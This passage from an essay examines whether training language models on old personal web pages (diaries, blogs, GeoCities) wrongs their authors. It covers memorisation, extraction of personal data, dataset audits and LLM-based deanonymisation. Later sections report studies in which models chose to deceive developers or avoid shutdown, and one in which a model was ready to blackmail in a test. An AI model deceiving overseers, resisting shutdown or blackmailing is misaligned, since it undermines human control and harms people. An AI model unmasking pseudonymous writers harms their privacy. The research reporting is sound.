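Viégas takes this account from Grudin and gives no figures, so it's unclear how many people left or how many groups suffered. Still, it shows that people who knew a space was public could be shocked when it became searchable. They had relied on the effort it took to find their messages. The messages were already public before DejaNews, so a simple contrast between public and private doesn't explain the reaction well.

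The precedent fits some early web pages better than others. Viégas points out that bloggers collected their own writing and kept old entries on display, whereas other people collected Usenet users' posts. A blogger in 2004 had more warning that old writing would stay public than a Usenet poster did in 1994. A GeoCities author whose page has reappeared on a mirror is closer to the Usenet poster, because a stranger made the copy.

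DejaNews also differs from model training because its purpose was to show people particular messages by particular users. The precedent applies most directly to a published corpus that anyone can search by name.

### An experiment with strangers who announced themselves

James Hudson and Amy Bruckman of the Georgia Institute of Technology tested how people in a public space reacted to being recorded (*Go Away*, 2004). For two weeks in March 2003 they entered public chatrooms on ICQ Chat under the name "Chat_Study". They waited a minute, posted one of three messages or nothing, and stayed five more minutes unless a moderator removed them. They sampled 525 rooms and analysed the 137 that had both a moderator and an active conversation.

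| What the researchers posted | Rooms | Share of rooms that ejected them |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28 | 29% |
| That they were recording the room for a study | 34 | 56% |
| The same, with a way to opt out | 36 | 72% |
| That they would like to record anyone who opted in | 39 | 62% |

Across the three kinds of message, moderators ejected the researchers from 63.3% of rooms. The differences between the messages were small enough to be chance. Hudson and Bruckman estimated that posting any message nearly quadrupled the odds of ejection, after allowing for room size and the number of moderators. In plain percentages, the rate of ejection slightly more than doubled.

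Hudson and Bruckman count ten ejections, out of 77, in which the moderator's parting remark objected to being studied, such as "This is a private room, no studies needed". In another 13 the moderator complained about spam or advertising. The researchers had posted a long, formal message in rooms full of short ones, and an unwelcome advertisement might have been received in much the same way. Even when they offered to record only volunteers, 62% of the rooms ejected them. Hudson and Bruckman say they can't separate dislike of being studied from dislike of being asked, or from a suspicion that researchers would record everyone anyway. A control message of the same length about something else would have helped show whether the rooms objected to the study or to the message itself.

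Moderators made these decisions, so the figures don't show what most people in each room wanted. When the researchers invited people to opt in, 4 out of 766 did, and when they offered a way to opt out, 2 out of 443 did. Treating silence as a choice would mean that nearly everyone in the first group refused and nearly everyone in the second agreed, though only about half of one percent of people acted in either group. Someone's failure to change a default is therefore weak evidence of what they want.

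In *Using Empirical Data to Reason about Internet Research Ethics*, a later paper on the same data, Hudson and Bruckman (2005) interpret the hostility as a sign that people expected privacy in public rooms. They then ask whether that expectation was reasonable. They borrow the question from *Katz v. United States* (1967), in which the US Supreme Court ruled on evidence from a tapped public telephone. Justice Harlan wrote that a person must actually expect privacy and that society must be prepared to recognise the expectation as reasonable.

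Hudson and Bruckman give two views of people who treated public chatrooms as private, and don't choose between them. One is that these people were mistaken, because the rooms were plainly public. The other is that it may be unfair to hold them to a fact that the medium obscures, since people have made the same mistake in many online settings, which suggests that the technology encourages it. Hudson and Bruckman don't conclude that research without consent must stop, and they argue that university ethics boards should often waive consent in chatroom studies because asking is impracticable. They had studied 2,260 usernames without asking, with the approval of their own university's board.

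The researchers expect the results to hold for similar chat services but say they can't predict how far they apply to home pages and blogs. Unlike a chat message, which scrolls away in minutes, a home page stays up so that people can find it. The experiment best supports the narrow claim that people who talk openly in front of strangers may still object when one of those strangers starts recording.

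### What an open page shows about its author's choice

The permissive view's best evidence that openness could be deliberate comes from LiveJournal. By 2004 its users could choose who saw each entry, and could sort their friends into groups and write for one group at a time. One woman in Utah told Viégas that only about 50 designated friends could read her journal, and that she had met all but three of them. Someone who locked an entry about a break-up but left one about a concert open had presumably chosen to make the second one public.

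LiveJournal let authors choose different readers for different entries, but most bloggers then had no such tool. Viégas found that 76% of respondents did nothing to limit who could read their posts, and that figure therefore includes both people who wanted openness and people whose software gave them little choice. Some bloggers could protect the whole blog with a password, but only one of the 23 people Nardi and colleagues interviewed had a password-protected blog.

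Some authors also left their pages open for convenience. Michael, who was sure that strangers didn't care about his photographs, said he hadn't made the blog private partly because leaving it open was easier. On LiveJournal, locking an entry could shut out a friend who didn't have an account. An open entry is therefore stronger evidence that its author chose to make it public when the author is known to have locked others.

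An outsider usually can't tell whether a LiveJournal author locked any entries. LiveJournal showed readers without permission only the open entries and didn't mark where locked ones would have been. A crawler gets the same view, so a developer who looks at the collected pages can't distinguish an author who locked half of their entries from one who had never heard of locks.

Some authors relied on obscurity rather than access controls to limit who read their pages. A Canadian blogger wasn't worried about describing colleagues because they didn't know the blog existed and weren't "particularly net-savvy". Others kept their blogs out of their host's directory, like an unlisted telephone number. Nardi and colleagues explain how this could fail. When a reader clicked a link on an unlisted blog, the browser sent that page's address to the linked site. If that site published a list of these addresses,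 a search engine could find the blog without its author knowing, even if the author had told only five people about it.

GeoCities authors who put up guestbooks and competed for awards wanted visitors, but in the 1990s they could reasonably expect those visitors to come from neighbouring pages or share their hobby. By 2004 many bloggers knew that search engines sent them strangers, and one in California wrote partly for the strangers who came looking for software tutorials. Such an author has much less reason to be surprised by an unknown reader than someone who put up a page in 1997.

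### Uses that nobody asked about

None of these surveys asked bloggers how they would feel about a program learning from their writing. The closest question, about posts staying online for a long time, was still about human readers. The evidence on audiences therefore doesn't directly show how authors would feel about training. An author who wrote for five friends might not mind it at all, because no acquaintance would learn anything new, while one who hoped for thousands of readers might object strongly, because those readers were supposed to know whose work they were reading.

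A third of the bloggers Pew surveyed thought that their readers were mostly strangers, so not all authors saw their pages as private. Leaving a page open also did not amount to a considered decision to accept any use, because many authors had few alternatives, many had little idea who was reading, and some had assumed that nobody would look.

Better evidence is available for some of these questions. LiveJournal's owner could publish the share of journals that ever used a lock, and how often their authors left other entries open, without revealing what anyone wrote. Viégas's questionnaire asked how likely people would be to write more carefully if they knew about everyone who read their blog. The article doesn't report the answers, which would help show how much authors relied on not knowing. Researchers with access to the GeoCities crawl could sample home pages from before 2000 and count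 how often authors addressed friends, fellow hobbyists or the whole world, and whether they said anything about copying. This would fill the largest gap, because the surveys here all come from the blogging years and none covers home pages from the 1990s.

Researchers could also survey former authors today. They would need to show them their own old pages and ask about specific uses, such as a historian's quotation, a searchable archive and a training run, because answers to a general question about AI would mostly reflect current opinions of AI companies. Even then, a woman of forty would be reporting what she thinks now about something she wrote at fifteen. Researchers can't learn from a survey what she would have said in 1999 if someone had explained language models to her, because she had no view on them then.

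## Whether training exposes a writer beyond the original readers

A woman who kept an open diary at fifteen probably cares whether her mother or her employer reads it. Training a language model on the diary could expose her to them in three ways. The model might repeat a passage, state a fact about her by name, or help someone work out that she wrote a page she had signed with a nickname. These risks differ greatly in size, and a page that the model is very unlikely to repeat may still reveal who wrote it.

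### Repeating a passage

Language models sometimes reproduce their training text. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of passages word for word, some of them rare and sensitive. Later work found that this happens more with larger models and with text repeated in the corpus, as *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) recounts. The effect of repetition is the best-corroborated finding in the field, according to the review in *FictionalQA* (2025).

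It follows from how pretraining works. The training procedure lowers the total

L = −Σ log p(token | the tokens before it),

where the sum runs over every token in the corpus. A diary entry that appears once contributes its tokens to this sum once. If five mirror sites carry the entry, it contributes them five times, and getting its exact wording right counts five times as much. After a single exposure, billions of other passages push the weights in other directions, and most of the entry's trace fades. Further copies renew it.

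Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Hubble*. They took passages from little-read books, invented biographies and other texts, and inserted each one into a corpus a random number of times, between 0 and 256. They then trained models on the corpus and checked whether standard statistical tests could tell the inserted texts from similar ones they had left out. The table gives the best result from four tests on their largest model, which had 8 billion weights and trained on 500 billion tokens. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

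| Copies in the corpus | Passages from little-read books | Invented biographies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.545 | 0.571 |
| 4 | 0.620 | 0.686 |
| 16 | 0.813 | 0.897 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 1.000 |

One copy left hardly any trace. These tests also show only whether a model was trained on a text, which is easier to establish than whether it can reproduce the text. When Wei and colleagues looked at Wikipedia passages, a model of the same size showed a measurable preference for texts with four copies, but it began to repeat them word for word only at sixteen.

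The same number of copies left a weaker trace in models trained on 500 billion tokens than in models trained on 100 billion. Commercial corpora are much bigger (Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens), and this dilution protects the diarist. But larger models memorise text from fewer copies, and the newest commercial models are probably far larger than Hubble's. Nobody outside the companies can say how the two effects balance.

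A model is therefore very unlikely to repeat a diary that a crawler collected once. It is somewhat more likely to repeat a GeoCities page found on three or four mirrors, though Hubble's models showed only faint traces of memorisation at that level of duplication. Developers reduce the risk further when they remove duplicates. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) reports that models trained on the original data generated ten times as much memorised text as models trained on deduplicated data. The simplest duplicate filters may miss mirrors that add their own banners or footers, because the copies no longer match exactly.

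A model is most likely to reproduce text that appears on thousands of pages, such as the footer that blogging software printed under posts, and repeating that text exposes nobody. The exception is a personal entry that strangers copied from site to site because it was funny or shocking. The copying already exposed its author to people beyond the original readers, and a model trained on the entry could do so again.

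### Memorised and recoverable

A model that completes a sentence correctly may just have guessed well. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares text a model had trained on with similar text it could not have seen. The researchers tested OLMo 2 32B, an Allen Institute for AI model whose training corpus is public, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before the corpus's cutoff date and 5,000 from after. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether it continued with exactly the right words.

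The model correctly produced 10-token continuations for 7.54% of the old passages and 1.84% of passages it had never seen, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation could have been guesswork. For continuations of 50 tokens, a sentence or two, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. Other sites copy Wikipedia heavily, so the 50-token rate for a diary that exists in one place should be lower than 0.74%.

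Averages like this hide large differences between texts. Cooper and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B on whole books, and found evidence that it had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* but almost nothing of another thriller, *Killer Instinct*. Even for *The Da Vinci Code*, only 12.3% of the text would be likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. Some of the other memorised passages are so improbable that, at a thousand attempts a second, producing one would take about seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues want to reserve "extractable" for passages that somebody could realistically obtain, which is also the more useful standard for a diarist who worries about being read.

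*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites other estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences, depending on the model, the data and the method. It also notes that a failed extraction doesn't show that a passage is absent. The open models that Cooper and colleagues tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and outsiders can't run the same comparison on a model whose training data is secret. Post-training doesn't fully prevent extraction, since researchers have got memorised text out of commercial chatbots despite their safeguards.

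### Stating a fact about someone

A model can also reveal facts from a page without repeating its wording. Wei and colleagues invented biographies that each included a birthplace, a university, a birthday, an email address and several other details. When a prompt supplied most of a biography, the 8-billion-weight model trained on the smaller corpus could fill in a missing detail almost every time after 16 copies. It did much worse when the prompt contained only the name. Someone who already knows most of the details is therefore best able to get the rest. For a teenage diary, that person is more likely to be a former classmate or an ex-boyfriend than a stranger, and those were the readers who worried the bloggers in the 2004 survey.

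In another run, Wei and colleagues replaced the identical copies with differently worded versions of the same biography. The model still learned the facts. When a biography appeared many times, this model was better than the one trained on identical text at answering questions that gave only a name. Removing duplicates would not prevent this, because the pages aren't duplicates. If twenty classmates each wrote in their own diaries about the same couple's divorce, the couple might be at more risk than any of the diarists. But the biographies in the experiment used full names, and a teenager who wrote "my best friend's parents" gave a model very little to link the divorce to particular people.

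Contact details are a more direct danger, since many people put an email address at the bottom of their home page. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, collected 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on the internet) from a training corpus. Pythia-6.9b, an older open model, reproduced 13.6% of them exactly when the researchers gave it the preceding words. The smallest model in the same family, with about a fortieth as many weights, reproduced 2.7%. The need for the preceding words limits the added exposure, because a person who has them often has the page as well. An address from 1998 may also be dead or belong to somebody else.

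Subramani and colleagues recommend that developers aggressively filter personal information out of their corpora, but an audit of a large scraped dataset shows that a filter can miss a lot.

### What the filters missed in CommonPool

DataComp CommonPool is a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned images, which researchers assembled in 2023 from Common Crawl's archives for 2014 to 2022. Its curators warned that it very probably contained sensitive material. They filtered out sexual and toxic content and used software to find faces, which the standard download tool blurs unless the user turns this off. By the time of the audit, people had downloaded the DataComp datasets about 2.2 million times.

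Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, examined a random thousandth of the collection, or 12.8 million items. They found credit cards, driving licences, passports, social security numbers and birth certificates. One item showed a child unconscious in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and condition in the caption. They also found résumés, and matched the details in 168 of them to public profiles to confirm that they described real people. From this they estimated that the full collection contains at least 136,000 such résumés. Some listed a disability, or the birth dates of the job-seeker's children.

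To test the blurring, they ran a commercial face detector on 100,000 random images and checked by hand the ones in which the curators' software had found no face. Of these, 854 contained a human face. Scaled up, that means the software missed faces in at least 100 million images. Most of these faces were small and hard to recognise, but many were clear.

Copies were also a problem in CommonPool. The auditors traced a military document showing a social security number to a social media account in the same person's name, but CommonPool had taken the document from a different site. Deleting the original would not have removed that copy. When the auditors tried the image links in 2025, about a fifth no longer worked, but anyone could still read the captions.

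The CommonPool audit is evidence about how well automatic cleaning works. The software missed faces in about one image in 120, though faces are among the easier things for software to recognise. Private remarks, like the one about a divorce in Brown and colleagues' example, are much harder. CommonPool is not a collection of diaries, and a model doesn't always reproduce personal data from its training corpus. Hong and colleagues argue that regulators should act on the dataset itself, because every model trained on it may inherit the same problems.

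### Linking an old page to its author

Pseudonymous pages were safe for a long time because finding their authors took hours of skilled work. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) found in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* that AI can now do much of this work. They studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to LinkedIn profiles under their real names. The researchers removed the links, names and other direct identifiers and gave the rest to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 of the users (67%), named the wrong person in 25 cases, and mostly gave no answer for the others. Each search cost between one and four dollars.

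Lermen and colleagues say these accounts were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous ones, since their owners had never tried to hide. The researchers avoided testing truly pseudonymous forum accounts for ethical reasons. They also tested interview transcripts that Anthropic had partly redacted before publishing, and they judged that the agent had identified 9 of 33 scientists.

Another experiment split each Reddit user's comments into two sets a year apart and tested whether the system could match the earlier set to the later one among 10,000 candidates. It matched about a third of the 5,000 users, and 99% of its matches were correct. An older statistical method matched almost nobody. Users who wrote more were much easier to match. A teenager's diary from 2003 is a harder case because the writer is now an adult, more than twenty years older, and none of the experiments covers that.

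Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a single text, without web search or a list of candidates, and asked who had written it. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, named the reviewer of 55% of some 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, none of which had ever been public. It also gave the right username for 31% of recent Reddit comments. When it reported at least 25% confidence, it was right 87% of the time.

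The model's success depended almost entirely on how much of a writer's other work it had probably seen in training. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same Reddit forum over the past year, but only 2% of comments by people with no earlier posts there. People who kept the many short-lived diaries that Perseus counted in 2003 are closer to the second group. None of Desai and colleagues' test sets contains old personal pages, and the correct answer on Reddit was a username rather than a legal name.

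The woman with the diary could still be at risk if she later became a prolific writer under her own name. A model that has learned her adult style and interests from her signed work might recognise them in a page she wrote at nineteen, even if that page was never in any corpus. The agent that Lermen and colleagues tested didn't need the diary in its training data, because it could search for the school, the town and the hobbies she mentioned. Leaving old diaries out of training would make models less likely to repeat them, but it would do little to stop models from linking them to their writers as long as the diaries remain online and models keep improving.

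Training on a diary can still expose its author. If she wrote hundreds of entries under a nickname, a model might connect the nickname to something she posts anonymously today, and it might be able to imitate her. Desai and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5, an earlier Anthropic model, to write comments in the style of particular Reddit accounts, giving it only the username and the forum. For accounts that the model rated as familiar and had already identified from real comments, it later attributed at least one of its own imitations to the target in 45% of cases. Because the judge was a model, this doesn't show that the imitations would fool the account owner's friends.

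Writers have few defences. Deleting old posts doesn't change models that have already trained on them, and having an AI rewrite a text gives only partial protection. Opus 5.5 identified who wrote 16.8% of Reddit comments before rewriting and 10.4% afterwards. Developers can do more, since a model can decline far more often than it usually does. Fable 5.2 gave no answer to 323 of 1,258 requests in one Anthropic product but to only 14 in another setting.

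When Lin and colleagues all but prohibited re-identifying GeoCities authors, they assumed a researcher would have to decide to do it and then put in the effort. The effort required used to protect authors even from people who ignored the norm.

### If nothing can be recovered

The three views disagree about whether a developer would still have wronged the diarist if it could show that no one would ever get anything about her out of its model.

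Defenders of open access would say that training does not expose a writer beyond the original readers. They would compare the model to a novelist who read two hundred LiveJournals and kept only a sense of how teenagers talk. This comparison holds only while the model doesn't recite what it read. A novelist who printed a paragraph from one of the diaries would be republishing it, and permission to learn from a page doesn't cover that. Memorisation should therefore worry defenders of training more than anyone, because their own argument fails when a model recites. They would probably blame linking on the person who asked the question. That seems partly right, but a developer who can make its model refuse shares some responsibility when it doesn't.

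Under contextual integrity, the diary's use still breaches the old norms, because the diary reached a company without any agreed terms. But the diarist loses almost nothing, so at the second stage, where loss is weighed against benefit, even a modest public benefit might justify the use. Brown and colleagues' weaker claim, about repeating text to strangers, would not apply, but their stronger claim, about training itself, would.

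It is hard to defend the claim that training invades a writer's privacy even when nobody learns anything about her. If a stranger secretly reads a diary and never mentions it, most people would say the stranger has done wrong, because someone now knows what the diarist wanted to keep among friends. Training alone doesn't give anyone that knowledge. The developer's stored copy of the pages is a better ground for complaint, since an employee could search it or a thief could steal it. Deleting the personal pages after training would largely answer that complaint, and any remaining objection would be about the use of the writer's work rather than her privacy.

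The archivists' argument depends on how much exposure there is, so a developer who could prove there was none would owe the author little restraint. That is hard to prove, because failure to extract a passage is weak evidence that nobody can. The tools are also improving fast, so a corpus that seems harmless with this year's model may not be harmless with the next one. Fable 5.2 identified nearly twice as many Reddit comments as Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released less than two months earlier. Allowing Fable 5.2 to reason for longer raised its success on accounts it barely knew from 8% to 38%.

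People can also wrong others by putting them at risk, even if no harm follows, as when a drunk driver gets home without hitting anyone. How serious the wrong is depends on the size of the risk, which is probably tiny for a diary with one copy and no real names. But developers take this small risk with many people. C4 alone contained more than half a million personal blogs, and if each had a one in ten thousand chance of a harmful disclosure, about fifty bloggers would suffer one. They would most likely be people whose pages others had copied or whose pages included their full names and addresses, and a developer could look for those pages before training.

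## How far personal web writing shapes a model's voice and values

A model can pick up a diarist's manner without being able to repeat a line of the diary or name its author. Some diarists wouldn't care, but others would dislike hearing a company's product talk the way they once talked to their friends. How seriously to take that dislike depends partly on how much old personal writing affects a model, and the effect of one diary is very different from the effect of several million.

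### One diary and four million

A 1,500-word diary comes to about 2,000 tokens, which would be one part in 7.5 billion of Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens. Removing it would make no measurable difference to the model.

If all 4.12 million blogs in Perseus's 2003 estimate had survived at 2,000 tokens each, they would total 8.2 billion tokens. The table compares one diary and all the blogs with three corpora. The sizes of C4 and of mC4-en, a later and much larger English corpus, come from Elazar and colleagues.

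| Corpus | Tokens | One diary | All 4.12 million blogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 154 billion | 1 part in 77 million | 5.4% |
| mC4-en | 2.7 trillion | 1 part in 1.35 billion | 0.30% |
| Llama 3's training data | 15 trillion | 1 part in 7.5 billion | 0.05% |

These estimates may be too high, because many of the blogs stopped almost at once or have since vanished, and filters drop a good deal of amateur writing. They may also be too low. The average blog in C4 may have run to nearly 12,000 tokens, and at that length the 4.12 million blogs would make up 0.33% of the largest corpus. If the 55.6 million surviving GeoCities pages averaged 500 tokens, they would add another 0.19%. Blogging also kept growing after 2003. The early web's share of a 15-trillion-token corpus is probably between a few hundredths of a percent and about one percent.

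Even a small share of personal writing in the training data can affect a model's style, because style repeats across diaries in a way that facts don't. A model tends to lose the exact wording of an entry that appears only once in its training data. But thousands of diarists opened with an apology for not having posted lately, or addressed readers as if they were all in the same class. A model can therefore learn how teenagers complained on LiveJournal while retaining almost nothing of any one complaint.

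The diarist's share and the bloggers' combined share support different moral claims. The diarist contributed one part in 7.5 billion, so she can't say that the model's voice is hers, or ask for control over it in proportion to her contribution. She can still make claims that don't depend on her influence, for example that a company copied something she wrote for twenty people. The four million bloggers together have a better claim to have affected the model, but none of them can make it alone, and they never formed a body to make it for them.

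Even if each page contributes next to nothing to a model, it doesn't follow that the developer owes nothing for any of them. Someone who skimmed a tenth of a cent from each of a billion bank accounts would have taken a million dollars, and the smallness of each loss would be no defence. The comparison is unfair to developers in one respect, because the diarists still have their diaries. But it does show that a company that took all the pages in one decision has to justify taking all of them.

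### Blogs of every age

Personal writing from all periods makes up far more of the web than early personal pages alone. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted a cleaned 200-billion-token sample of Common Crawl's pages into 24 topics and 24 formats. A large language model labelled tens of thousands of pages, and a small classifier trained to imitate those labels sorted the rest. The largest format was the personal blog, defined as writing by an individual, typically about personal experiences and opinions. It accounted for 22.9% of the tokens, compared with 11.5% for product pages, the next largest format, and 3.6% for encyclopaedia-style articles.

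The 22.9% figure is six times the 3.8% that The Washington Post found in C4, probably mainly because the Post's reporters sorted whole websites, while Wettig and colleagues sorted pages. A personal essay on a technology site could therefore count as a blog in Wettig's study but not in the Post's. Classifier errors explain less of the gap, since the classifier matched the large model on about 92% of the pages where the large model was confident. Neither study separated pages by age, and much of the 22.9% must postdate the early web, because Common Crawl only began collecting in 2008.

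Developers' filters greatly change the share of personal blogs in training data. FineWeb-Edu, which rates pages for educational value, cut blogs to 16.2% of the tokens it selected. DCLM-fasttext, which favours text resembling a reference set made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4, raised them to 26.0% and nearly tripled the share of creative writing. It also nearly doubled the share of encyclopaedic articles, so these figures don't show that chatbots talk like bloggers. But developers who select for conversational text may unintentionally favour amateur writers.

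Wettig and colleagues also trained models of about a billion weights on different mixtures of web text. When they chose topics and formats to suit two benchmark tests, average accuracy across nine tests rose from 51.6% to 54.6%. The mixture for exam-style questions had six times the usual share of academic writing, and the one for common-sense questions raised personal blogs to 31.5% of the text. They warn that these mixtures are sensitive to noise and may not carry over to larger models.

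None of the nine tests measured voice or values, but the experiment helps show how amateur writing gets into training data or is left out. If developers choose their data mixtures by scores on question-answering tests, they incidentally determine how much the model is trained on people's writing about their own lives.

### When kinds of text change conduct

Several experiments have tested whether the kind of text a model is trained on changes how it behaves. None used diaries, so their relevance depends on how similar diaries are to the text they used.

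In *Experiences Build Characters*, Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) continued pretraining separate copies of Llama 3 8B on legal, biomedical, literary and other text. To keep the comparison fair, they sampled each kind of text down to 68.6 million tokens, about as much as 34,000 diaries of 1,500 words. They then gave each version a multiple-choice personality test adapted from the Big Five, a standard set of traits in psychology. The versions had different personality profiles. For instance, those trained on text with more commands tended to score higher for extraversion.

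Wang and colleagues call this link causal, but their collections differ in subject and vocabulary as well as in how often commands appear in them. The researchers also added the text after the model's original pretraining, with no later text to dilute it. The same 34,000 diaries scattered through 15 trillion tokens would almost certainly have less effect.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger test in *Alignment Pretraining* by changing the pretraining text from the start. They trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights, each on about 550 billion tokens, and varied only the text about AI systems. They described situations to each model and asked it to choose between a well-behaved action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The version trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Removing most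 of the text about AI lowered this to 31%. Adding invented documents about AI systems behaving well, at about 1% of the total, lowered it to 9%.

So 1% of a corpus can matter a great deal, but this 1% was unusually concentrated. For each question, Tice and colleagues had generated nearly 3,000 documents in which an AI faced a similar situation and chose well. The misaligned share also fell, from 40% to 6%, on questions for which they had generated no documents, but those questions were still about AI. A diary from 1999 contains almost nothing about how an AI assistant should behave, so it can't influence the assistant's conduct in this way.

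Personal web writing might shape a model's voice and values indirectly. On one account of pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of speaker, because guessing what sort of person wrote a text helps predict the next word. Post-training then assembles the assistant from these characters. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual result as the nearest available "interpolation of voices" from the corpus, lightly anchored by post-training. On this account, diaries should be rich material, because a diary holds many entries in which one person reacts to events and judges them, while a product page reveals very little about its writer.

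Minder and colleagues wanted to replace this accidental mixture with a character they designed. They took about a tenth of the documents in a 500-billion-token corpus and had another model insert short first-person comments, averaging 53 tokens, that judged each document by a written set of principles. The comments made up 0.55% of the training text. Models trained on them from the beginning of pretraining later ranked truthfulness and justice highest when choosing between actions in moral dilemmas, whereas the other models favoured learning and creativity. Adding the comments only at the end of pretraining didn't change the ranking.

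Tice and colleagues had found that adding their documents late captured most of the benefit. The two experiments used different text and different tests, so both findings may be right. If Minder and colleagues' result is the more general one, it supports the idea that diaries have a lasting effect on a model, because personal writing appears throughout pretraining. But each inserted comment followed a special marker that later introduced the assistant's replies, so the model had in effect learned in advance to treat the opinions in those comments as the assistant's. Nothing in a corpus labels a diarist's opinions that way.

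### Character or resemblance

Other researchers have looked inside models for traces of character. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, prompted a model to write as, say, a malicious character and then as a harmless one, and averaged its internal activations in each case. The difference between the two averages is a "persona vector":

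v = h⁺ − h⁻

Here h⁺ is the average activation for text that shows the trait, and h⁻ is the average for text that shows its opposite. Adding a multiple of v to the activations while the model writes makes the trait stronger.

Researchers looked for vectors for malice, sycophancy, rudeness and humour in copies of the open model OLMo 3 saved at different points in pretraining. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and vectors from early in pretraining still altered the finished chatbot. Malice reached full strength quickly, while humour was barely detectable even by the end.

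This suggests that much of a model's repertoire doesn't depend on any particular source. If the model can learn rudeness from the first fraction of a percent of a mixed corpus, rude text must be nearly everywhere, and plenty would remain if every LiveJournal were removed. Humour may be different, because a trait that takes a whole corpus to learn may depend more on the sources where it is common, and personal writing could be one of them. Moskvoretskii and colleagues didn't test what happens to a trait when a source is removed.

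Not everyone accepts that training text works by changing a model's character. Researchers had found that a model fine-tuned on narrowly harmful examples often misbehaves much more widely, and some explained this as the model taking on an evil persona. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that responses were worse the closer a prompt was to the harmful training text in the model's internal representations. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between this distance and bad behaviour was −0.73, where −1 would mean that bad behaviour always decreased as distance grew. They conclude that the effect is fundamentally different from a change of persona.

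The two accounts make different predictions about diaries. If models learn characters, a large body of confessional writing could make the assistant's tone slightly warmer everywhere, even in a letter about tax. If Li and colleagues' pattern also holds for harmless text, diaries would matter mostly when a user writes something like a diary entry, such as a teenager's late-night message to a chatbot about a break-up. The second prediction seems more plausible for text that makes up a fraction of a percent of the corpus. It would also mean that diarists mostly influence the conversations where a model's manner matters most to the user.

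Training text can teach a model values that the text never states. In a safety test at Anthropic, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that harmless-looking training text, mostly fiction and role-play, could make a small model misbehave. An AI had searched for text with that effect, so the result is weak evidence of how often ordinary stories or diaries have it.

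### What post-training keeps

Most people use a model only after post-training, which could erase whatever the diaries contributed. In an experiment by Tice and colleagues, post-training did not erase the effect of the added documents. All four models went through identical post-training. Afterwards, when instructed to be helpful and harmless, the model trained on extra documents about well-behaved AI chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, against 34% for the ordinary model. Adding documents about badly behaved AI raised the misaligned share from 45% to 51% before post-training, but after post-training that model chose misaligned actions less often than the ordinary one.

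Post-training also helps determine which of the characters learned in pretraining a model displays. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that training on sample conversations suppressed rudeness, and that later training on pairs of better and worse answers suppressed malice and sycophancy. They write that pretraining sets a character and post-training "only tunes its volume". That may understate the importance of post-training, because if it suppresses a character entirely, users never see that character.

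Evidence from a commercial model points more strongly towards post-training. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026), by members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that many of Gemini's safety-related traits come from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates sample answers, usually written by another model. The team traced two odd traits, confusion about dates and a readiness to blackmail in a contrived test, largely to the model that had written the answers. Having a different model answer a small set of the prompts removed the traits, but deleting those prompts didn't.

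They also studied a tendency to express negative emotion, which depended less on the teacher. One explanation they consider is that the sample answers didn't fully specify this behaviour. If so, something else must have influenced it, and pretraining is an obvious candidate. Diaries contain a lot of negative emotion, but so do comment sections and novels.

The opinions of a minority can fare badly at this stage. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, built post-training sets from American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They varied the share p of examples that gave the first group's answer, from 0 to 100%, and then counted how often the trained model sided with each group:

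Agr(p) = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which the model gave the first and the second group's answer. If the model mirrored its training set, Agr(p) would equal p. Instead, it tended to side with the larger group more often than that group's share of the training answers, for example more than 70% of the time when the share was 70%. Letting the model reason before it answered largely removed the excess.

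Liu and colleagues also tried to remove the preference. Another round of training on sample answers, split about evenly between the groups, returned the model to neutral whatever its starting point. Training on pairs of answers left much of the original preference in place. When they used a model with a preference to teach a smaller one, the smaller model picked up the preference even though the teaching text contained no opinion questions.

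Amateur text may well help a model understand the people who wrote it, but what the model says in its own voice also depends on a later and much smaller set of texts, which companies or their contractors choose. This weakens the inclusion argument, because if the people who wrote the diaries are a minority in that set, they may have less than their share of influence on the model's voice.

On the present evidence, personal writing as a whole probably makes a real difference to the range of voices a model can produce, and the early web makes a small one. Its effect is likely smaller on a chatbot's default manner, and smaller still on the values a company deliberately trains. Wettig and colleagues have published their labelled corpus, so researchers could test these guesses by training two models that differ only in whether they saw personal blogs, giving both the same post-training, and comparing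 how they respond to someone describing a bad day. Separating old blogs from new ones would be harder, because few old pages carry a date.

### Learning a manner from strangers

If the experiment found that personal web writing shapes a model's voice and values, that alone would not show that the developer needed the writers' permission. Human writers also learn from strangers' pages, and few people think a novelist who read two hundred LiveJournals needed the diarists' permission. Anyone who thinks the developer needed it would have to explain how the two cases differ.

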